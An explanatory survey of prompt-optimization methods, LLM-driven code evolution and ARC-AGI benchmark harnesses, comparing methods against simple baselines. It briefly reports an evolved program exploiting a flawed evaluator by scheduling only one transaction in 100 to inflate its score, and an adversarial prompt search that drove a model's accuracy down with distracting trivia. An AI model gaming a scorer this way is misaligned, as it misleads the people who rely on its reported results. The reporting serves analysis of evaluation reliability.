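Changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs with eight attempts per problem, 8.3 points below gpt-oss-120b. With 32 attempts, it scored 26 in a single run. All attempts shared the same five hours, so each had less time, and accuracy per attempt fell from 61% to 52%.

The competition's 2024 winner solved 29 problems using 48 samples per problem, and the 2025 winner solved 34 using 64 samples. In 2026, Nitarach's best run solved 42 using an unmodified newer model and eight samples per problem, while the top score on the leaderboard was at least 46. The problems changed each year, so the scores are not directly comparable.

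### Tasks on which varied prompts helped

Larger changes of approach have worked better than rewording the prompt. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary chains of thought with samples in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it. This combination was more accurate than plain voting and needed 9.3 times fewer samples, with two samples being enough on 78.6% of the tasks. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the computer doing the arithmetic, and some of the reduction in samples may come from stopping early.

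The 2023 paper *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* used the same kind of mixture to decide when to accept a cheap model's answer and when to call an expensive one. Mixing the two formats consistently beat using chains of thought alone. The advantage remained when the temperature was raised from 0.4 to 0.8, so random sampling did not replace the variety that came from a second format.

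Varied prompts also helped models check mathematical proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that smaller models often accept flawed proofs because they repeat the flawed argument or silently fill in a missing step. One of their prompts makes use of the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial. Other prompts ask the model to check each step, or to check whether the proof uses theorems correctly.

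Naik and colleagues' final judge makes 12 calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs) from 75.5% with its best single prompt to 85.2%. Twelve calls with varied prompts also beat twelve calls with the same prompt, so the gain did not come only from making more calls. But the judge benefited from outside information, because a coding agent refined the prompts and the voting rule on 200 proofs that experts had graded, and the researchers chose the final version on 400 more. The same prompts also helped models that had not been used to tune them.

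A proof can only be judged correct or incorrect, so wrong judgments are all the same, whereas wrong answers to a contest problem can scatter. If a general prompt usually misses a certain kind of error in a proof, repeating it will not help, but a prompt that tells the model to look for that error may catch it. This could explain why varied prompts helped here and made no clear difference in AIMO 3.

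### Four ways to search for a prompt

Four methods illustrate how searches for a reusable prompt have developed:

- APE, from 2022, has a model write a set of candidate prompts, scores them on examples and keeps the best.
- OPRO repeats the process. In each round it shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one.
- MIPRO chooses worked examples as well as instructions. Its second version, MIPROv2, runs the system on training questions and collects successful solutions to use as examples. It then tries combinations of instructions and examples, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next combination.
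- GEPA shows a model what the system did on a few questions and what went wrong, and asks it to rewrite the prompt.

The statistical model in MIPROv2 greatly reduces the number of combinations of instructions and examples it has to test. The version used in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each prompt, which gives 324 combinations for one prompt and about 105,000 for a system with two.

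OPRO's main limitation is that a score does not show why a prompt failed. In addition to the score, GEPA uses the model's reasoning, the results of its tool calls and written feedback from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA splits its labelled examples into a training set to learn from and a validation set for comparing prompts. Suppose it has three prompts so far and four validation questions, with each answer scored 1 or 0.

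| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

The program first finds the best prompts for each question. It drops A because B does at least as well on every question and better on some. It keeps C, which has the same average as A but is the only prompt that solves question 4. B is among the best on three questions and C on one, so the program picks B for revision with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

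Suppose it picks B, and B's task is to write a second search query after a first search has found part of the answer. The program runs B on three training questions and finds the right documents for one. The feedback lists the documents that were missed. In one failure, the first search found the population of a small parish, but the question asked about the whole region. A model reads the feedback and adds an instruction to search for the wider region instead of rephrasing the question. This advice appears in a prompt that GEPA actually produced for HotpotQA.

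The program then runs the new prompt on the same three questions. If the new prompt solves two, it has beaten B, so the program scores it on the full validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise the program discards it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Keeping prompts like C seems to improve results. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, the rule that keeps them raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

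### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. They measured the budget in rollouts, each of which runs the system on one example and scores the result. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while MIPROv2 had about as many as GEPA. In the table, HoVer tests whether a system finds the documents needed to check a claim, IFBench whether it follows precise instructions, and PUPA whether it can use an outside model without revealing private information.

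| Qwen3-8B | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

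GEPA beat GRPO by about six points on average with a sixth of the rollouts. The largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where a prompt can include instructions on what to search for. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, and GRPO did better on AIME. GEPA's 4.7-point gain on AIME amounts to less than one and a half of the 30 problems.

GEPA and GRPO differed in how much feedback they received as well as in method. GRPO learned from scores alone, while GEPA also received written feedback about each failure. In most of these tests, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but the gap between the two methods was similar when GRPO trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer.

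The comparison with TextGrad, another method that revises prompts using written feedback, is a fairer test of the search itself because Agrawal and colleagues gave TextGrad nearly the same feedback as GEPA. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score was 53.0 with the starting prompts, 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. Prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3-8B, reused unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, which suggests that they mostly contain knowledge about the tasks rather than tricks that suit one model.

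Much of that knowledge comes from the labels. GEPA prompts the revising model to find niche facts about the task in the feedback and write them into the prompt. A baseline without labelled examples has no access to these facts, so the gain over the starting prompt comes partly from outside information and partly from better use of the model.

### What the search costs

GEPA uses most of its budget to check new prompts on the validation set, which has 300 questions for HotpotQA. A revision that fails its first test uses six rollouts, three for the old prompt and three for the new one, but one that passes uses 306. A budget of 6,871 rollouts therefore allows at most 21 new prompts to reach full validation.

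Whether searching for a better prompt is worthwhile depends on how often the developer reuses it. A vote over five samples takes four extra rollouts per question, so on HotpotQA voting would use as many extra rollouts as the search after about 1,700 questions. Beyond that, the search uses less compute, apart from what a longer prompt adds. The published comparisons do not include voting, so they do not show which method would be more accurate for the same total compute.

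The six GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total, and the MIPROv2 searches cost $76. Rollout counts leave out the calls that rewrite prompts. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) instead counts all the input and output tokens of a search, and reports that its own method used fewer than GEPA or MIPROv2 on every dataset. It ran each search only once per dataset because of the cost, so its accuracy figures do not show how much results vary between runs of the same search.

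### Tight budgets

In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six methods only 250 calls each. They used five models and seven benchmarks, and ran each combination three times. Every search started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its 105 runs, and OPRO did so in 24%. On five of the benchmarks, GEPA's validation set had 300 questions, so the budget ran out before it had finished scoring the starting prompt. These results reflect a poor setting for GEPA rather than a general failure, since it caught up with the new method, BudgetAPO, when given 1,000 calls on Gemma-4-31B.

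BudgetAPO tests every candidate prompt on the same 10 to 30 questions and has no separate validation stage. To choose the number of questions, it first uses 16 calls to measure how much scores vary between questions, and it uses more questions when scores vary more. It gives three failed questions to the model that writes the next candidates.

| Average over five models | Starting prompt | GEPA | OPRO | MIPROv2 | BudgetAPO |
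|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.5 | 64.6 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 73.3 |
| IFBench | 44.8 | 46.1 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| CollIE (exact word and sentence counts) | 52.8 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| SuperGPQA | 42.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| MBPP+ | 76.5 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| All seven benchmarks | 59.0 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 63.5 |

BudgetAPO's largest gains came on HotpotQA and on two benchmarks that check whether the model follows precise instructions. It gained less than three points on graduate-level knowledge and short programs. The gains also did not carry over to other tasks. In a test on five benchmarks, a prompt raised the score by 7.1 points on the task it was written for and lowered it by 0.3 on the others.

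### Choosing a winner with noisy scores

The highest-scoring prompt in a search may have come first only by luck. On SuperGPQA, a score based on ten questions has a standard error of about 15 points. If 20 equally good prompts each had an independent error of that size, the highest-scoring one would appear about 28 points better than it was. Testing every prompt on the same questions reduces this problem because the difficulty of the questions affects all the prompts alike, but random sampling still adds noise.

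The scores used to choose between prompts can be noisy. In one BudgetAPO run, the program accepted a prompt that scored 76.6% on its test questions. In the next round, the model proposed exactly the same text, which this time scored 82.0%, so the program accepted it as an improvement. Across 34 combinations of model and benchmark, the median rank correlation between a prompt's score during the search and its score on new questions was only 0.20.

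GEPA's first test is noisy too. Suppose two prompts each have an independent 50% chance of solving any question. On three questions, the new prompt will beat the old one 34% of the time, even though it is no better. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) also point out in *AdaGEPA* that a revision can correct the errors it was meant to fix but cause others. Their version of GEPA replaces at most one of the three training examples with one that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. On dialogues not used in the search, its prompts did better with half the budget than GEPA's did with the full budget.

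Testing on new questions is the best protection against these errors. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA with only 24 validation tasks, then tested the result on 500 tasks whose topics had not appeared in the search. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear improvement but smaller than the gain on the validation tasks.

Some searches make the prompt worse. Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, saw relatively severe losses in several cases with OPRO and two other methods on small models. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports an even larger loss for GEPA on hard arithmetic problems, from 62.4% to 34.0%, with 30 training and 50 test questions. This result is weak evidence because it comes from a reimplementation of GEPA, and the original method keeps the starting prompt in its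 pool and can return it. A fixed prompt written for mathematics scored 70.0% in the same test without any search.

### Gains from the answer format

A prompt can raise a score without helping the model find more right answers. The HotpotQA scorer that Liu, Wang and colleagues used compares the words in the reply with those in the answer key. If the key is "15 December" and the model replies "It took place on 15 December", two of the six words match, so precision is 1/3. Recall is 1 because the reply contains the whole answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5, so this correct reply gets half credit.

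In one HotpotQA search with Gemma-4-31B, both GEPA and OPRO returned the starting prompt, which scored 50.2% and 49.7% in two tests. BudgetAPO's prompt, which describes how answers are scored and instructs the model to copy the shortest exact answer from the text and write nothing else, scored 68.9%. MIPROv2 and another method produced prompts with almost the same sentence about scoring, which suggests that it came from the task description given to every method. A developer could have added that sentence to the starting prompt without running a search.

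Formatting can also lower scores a lot. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME 2025. The prompt they found surrounded the instruction on how to write the answer with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the instruction instead of a number.

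A careful hand-written prompt is therefore a better baseline than a five-word one. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) started from such a prompt for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. GEPA raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5% on one part of the benchmark and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another. The new prompt had 1,599 tokens instead of 358, which adds 1,241 input tokens to every later call.

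## Evolving programs with a language model

The loop that GEPA applies to prompts also works on computer programs. A model rewrites a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and good versions go into later prompts. This method, called code evolution, has produced new results in mathematics. It is less clear how much the evolution itself contributed to them, because each run also draws many samples, selects among them with an exact score, and starts from a problem that experts have set up.

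### The loop, worked on circle packing

The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A user of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit the last circle into a gap between four others, where its radius can be at most 0.1 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.041. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that the centers of any two circles are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. It then returns the sum of all the radii, here 2.541.

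Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of five steps:

1. The software picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as pieces of code to find and replace.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
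5. The software adds the program and its score to the database.

In circle packing, one change might enlarge the central circles, and a later one might add a numerical optimizer that adjusts all the centers and radii together. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum of the radii from 2.634 to 2.6358. The database sometimes supplies a weaker program as the parent, because that program may contain a useful idea.

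For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search procedure, so ordinary code does much of the searching. The program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it.

### Discoveries and exact scores

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, made what Google DeepMind (2023) describes as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems using language models. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve edits files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969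 method.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a case in which AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third turned the proof into Lean code. It also lists several problems on which AlphaEvolve did not get close to the best possible result.

A wrong suggestion from the model only wastes computation if the evaluator is exact, but the search may exploit any flaw in the evaluator. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on several tasks. In one task, programs had to schedule database transactions so that they finished quickly, but the evaluator did not check that every transaction was in the schedule. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction out of 100 in each workload and scored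 21,277, while EvoX's best program scheduled all of them and scored 4,386. More search made the over-optimization worse. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit, so a single run would probably have missed it.

### Two simple baselines at $20 per problem

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents an open-source system designed to need fewer samples. The system rejects near-copies of earlier programs and learns which of several language models to call. It found a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's with only 150 programs.

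*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling draws up to 2,000 programs from one prompt and keeps the best. The sequential baseline draws programs in generations of 20. To each prompt for the next generation, it adds three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully, with their scores, and it starts over after ten generations. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and the same problem description. The paper includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

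| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
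| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. The sequential baseline beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. The table is therefore better evidence against ShinkaEvolve's extra components than against showing the model earlier programs.

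Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. Oved and colleagues show that single runs can mislead. On a data-transfer planning task, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three systems with one run and the highest with 40. The models in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison also differed. The baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also called two cheaper Gemini models.

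Comparisons among evolutionary systems do not show whether evolution is needed. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared their system with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on matching budgets, and theirs found the best solution on six of nine problems. They credit the interaction of its parts, which include refining strong programs, borrowing ideas from other programs and rewriting the prompts. A comparison with a simple baseline would show how much of the result requires any of these parts.

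Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other areas. When each method wrote 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests with hard optimization problems. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, the sequential baseline beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in six, but independent sampling beat it in only two. First drafts almost never ran in these competitions, so both baselines needed an extra step that repaired programs using their error messages.

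### Expert hints and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints. It gives the best known total, suggests placing circles in the corners, and recommends a standard optimizer. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a plain description of the task. This is weak evidence that the hints help, because even if they had no effect, four successes in six runs would favor the hinted prompt this strongly one time in five.

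The same hints lowered the total from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for the sequential baseline. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints address mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. A different hint, code that calculates the best radii for given centers, let independent sampling match ShinkaEvolve's packing with 1,000 samples. Whether a system needs few samples may therefore depend on its prompt.

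Changing the problem's formulation had a clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. Any suitable function gives a bound. Earlier work, including AlphaEvolve's, built the function from four Hermite polynomials and searched for the best coefficients. Every method reached a bound of 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then lowered the bound to 0.3482 for the same $20. This improvement of 0.0039 is about 20 times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the earlier record of 0.3523.

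When every method already reaches the best result that a problem's formulation allows, a better search algorithm cannot help. People still do most of the work of finding a better formulation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering which constraints and scores led to valid solutions.

The score can also make gradual progress easier by giving partial credit. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but with no three rows and three columns whose nine shared cells are all ones. Each program produced one grid that had to be valid and another that earned partial credit for having few violations. Using OpenEvolve, they established three previously unknown maximums and set lower bounds for 41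 more, at $15 to $30 per case. They did not test independent sampling with the same score, so it is unknown how much the evolution contributed.

### Searching for agent designs

The evolved program can also be a harness. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design one for AIME problems, with GPT-4.1-nano as the model and at most ten calls per problem. The winning design had three solvers with different roles, three reviewers and a final editor. It beat majority voting on the 2024 problems used in the search.

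Gideoni and colleagues compared it on AIME 2025 with a design from the earlier system ADAS and with the best of 50 independently sampled designs. All three did worse than a simple vote over five or ten answers. The three designs' accuracy fell by more than ten points between the 2024 and 2025 problems, while accuracy with voting fell by about five.

Much of the difference probably comes from using noisy scores to choose a winner, as in prompt search. The searches tested each design three times on 30 problems. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a design's score to half a point would take roughly 60 tests per problem. With three tests per problem, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good designs would appear about five points better than it was. When retested, the designs from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling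 were about equally accurate.

Retesting the most promising fifth of the designs during the search helped independent sampling find one that did about as well as a vote over ten answers. But a developer can set up that vote without a search, and testing a single design typically costs $1 to $10.

### Larger budgets and gradual improvement

The kissing-number problem is the strongest evidence that simple methods are not always enough. The problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593, one more than the previous record, while none of the methods in the $20 test got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, and its users may have supplied more expert knowledge. The gap may also exist because models in the test tended to write a set of spheres from scratch, whereas AlphaEvolve often gives each new program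 the best construction so far, which lets small improvements accumulate.

Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets. They cite work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

Some experiments do show evolution gaining an advantage as the budget grows. In Lange and colleagues' own test on circle packing, building on later programs did better than repeatedly changing the starting program without feedback. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tests evolution on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving, while independent prompting gained little after the first few draws. But comparing the methods at the same number of proposals favors evolution, because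 its prompts contain earlier programs and so use more tokens.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this difference with GPT-5 mini. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. They compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve with independent sampling on five tasks, using up to 28 to 48 million tokens. They removed schedules that skipped transactions. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, as a range over the three systems.

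| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal cost, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It had a larger lead in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the larger lead to a long series of small improvements, in which editing a good program keeps making it better.

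However, a small percentage can be a large gain in circle packing, where the record is only 3.7% above the simple grid's 2.541. A 4% lead there may be the difference between an obvious arrangement and an excellent one. Evolution was also still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly leveled off, so an even larger budget would probably have favored evolution.

### Revision without an archive

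Evolution revises programs in response to feedback and keeps an archive of them to show the model. A developer can separate these two parts, and Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, tested each on 40 ALE-Bench problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 600,000 tokens per problem, and every method received results from five public test cases. Hidden cases determined the final score. The researchers' own method, FlashEvolve, usually starts each new round of revisions from the best program so far.

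| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, no revision | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, reimplemented | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Short chains, each started afresh | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

Short chains of revisions beat both independent programs and the archive-based search by over 130 points. Starting later chains from the best program gave no measurable benefit. Archived programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which left fewer tokens for new attempts. In a related test, ShinkaEvolve with double the budget still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve with the original budget. Xu and colleagues used their own version of ShinkaEvolve, so another implementation might do better.

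More detailed feedback also helped the model repair programs. When the prompt gave only the number of valid cases and the total score, the next revision fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs. Adding error messages and results for each case raised this to 52%, but the effect on the final score was too small to distinguish from chance.

Revision beat independent sampling less consistently in other tests. On ten newer contests, best-of-N scored 75.2% and short chains 73.2%, while the ShinkaEvolve version scored 62.1%. With Gemini 3 Flash on ALE-Bench, the five methods tested scored within 42 points of one another.

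## Benchmark records under different harnesses

Most of the experiments so far compare methods on the same model and the same problems. Record scores on public benchmarks are harder to interpret, because a new record often comes with a newer model, a new harness and a larger budget at once. The later ARC-AGI benchmarks are among the better documented cases. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, plots each score against cost, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between two harnesses.

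### Testing rules on a task's own examples

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format of the original grid puzzles but makes them harder. A typical task has three example pairs, and the solver may submit two answers for each test grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loops that many of that year's systems used. The model writes candidate rules as Python programs or in ordinary language. The harness tests each rule on the examples and shows the model the errors, and the model revises the rule until it reproduces every example.

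For example, in a task with rows of numbers instead of grids, the first example might turn 1 2 3 into 3 2 1, and the second 2 5 4 into 4 5 2. The model first proposes sorting from largest to smallest, which fits the first example but turns the second into 5 4 2. After seeing the mismatch, it proposes reversing the row, which fits both examples, but so does swapping the first and last numbers. On the test row 1 2 3 4, reversing gives 4 3 2 1 and swapping gives 4 2 3 1. The examples are therefore an imperfect verifier, although here the harness could submit both answers.

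The examples are part of the question, so they are also available to a single chain of thought. The harness adds an exact test of each rule and many more model calls.

The company Poetiq built a harness for Gemini 3 Pro. In tests that Chollet and colleagues verified, it raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31, a factor of 38, and Chollet and colleagues report no run that used independent samples at the same cost.

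A rough calculation suggests that such a run might have done about as well. Coverage would rise from 31% to 54% with 38 samples if its negative logarithm followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.18. That exponent is just below the range that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for small models on competition mathematics, but those models and tasks are very different, and a power law may not hold for so few samples. A selector would also have to choose among the independent samples, though it could use the same examples to reject wrong rules. Poetiq's result shows what score is possible at $31 per task, but it does not show that revising rules works better than drawing new ones.

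A model can also use more reasoning tokens than a task needs. On one puzzle from the original ARC-AGI, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

Scores rose even more in the competition for open systems, and that rise is harder to explain. The 2025 winner scored 24% at $0.20 per task, but it trained its weights further on the examples in each task, so it was not a fixed model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open system in which independent agents write and test programs, and a refiner then inspects and revises their answers. The system also used a newer open model, compressed to fit on four graphics processors and modified to produce output faster. In one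 entry, the model's weights were also trained further. The system scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

### A score that counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games that have no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of colors and a list of legal actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

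The baseline, drawn from about 500 members of the public, is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. Many did not complete every level, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Under this scoring rule, trying many moves in the game lowers the score, but reasoning for longer between moves does not. A harness can also test thousands of moves in its own simulation of the game without losing points.

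### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

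OpenAI changed the harness so that it retained the reasoning from earlier calls and summarized a long history, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model no longer had to work out the game again before each move, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. Both sides have a point because they measure different things. A common harness shows how models perform under the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gain may come from removing the disadvantage of testing them without it.

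### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next large model under both harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The second, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for non-public games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
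|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The Provider Adapter's better results cost less, so more computation cannot explain the gain. Its highest score cost 28% less than the standard harness's highest score, and at the same effort level it saved between 34% and 60%. Total costs could be misleading if failed games ran longer, but the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

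Longer reasoning before each move does not explain the gain either. With reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than the standard harness at maximum effort. Higher effort made the adapted runs cheaper, probably because better plans took fewer moves and therefore fewer calls.

The extra material in the harness comes from the model's own earlier work, not from expert hints or answers, so the harness is a better procedure at lower cost. The improvement is in memory and does not imply that the model reasons better at any one step.

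Memory matters much more here than in the tests of debate and self-correction, where reading earlier answers often didn't help. A mathematics prompt contains the entire problem, so the model has all the information it needs for each new sample, but in an unfamiliar game it has to discover the rules by acting. If the model works out on move 20 that a switch opens a door, and a later call doesn't include that conclusion, it must infer it again from the history or repeat the experiment, and repeating the experiment lowers the score.

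The results do not separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of compaction. At zero effort there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so how the harness handles long histories may account for much of the gain in that row. OpenAI found that each change helped GPT-5.6 Sol but published only one combined score. Oddly, low effort scored 17.5% under the standard harness, while no reasoning scored 35.2%. Small differences within that column may not mean much, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points in every row.

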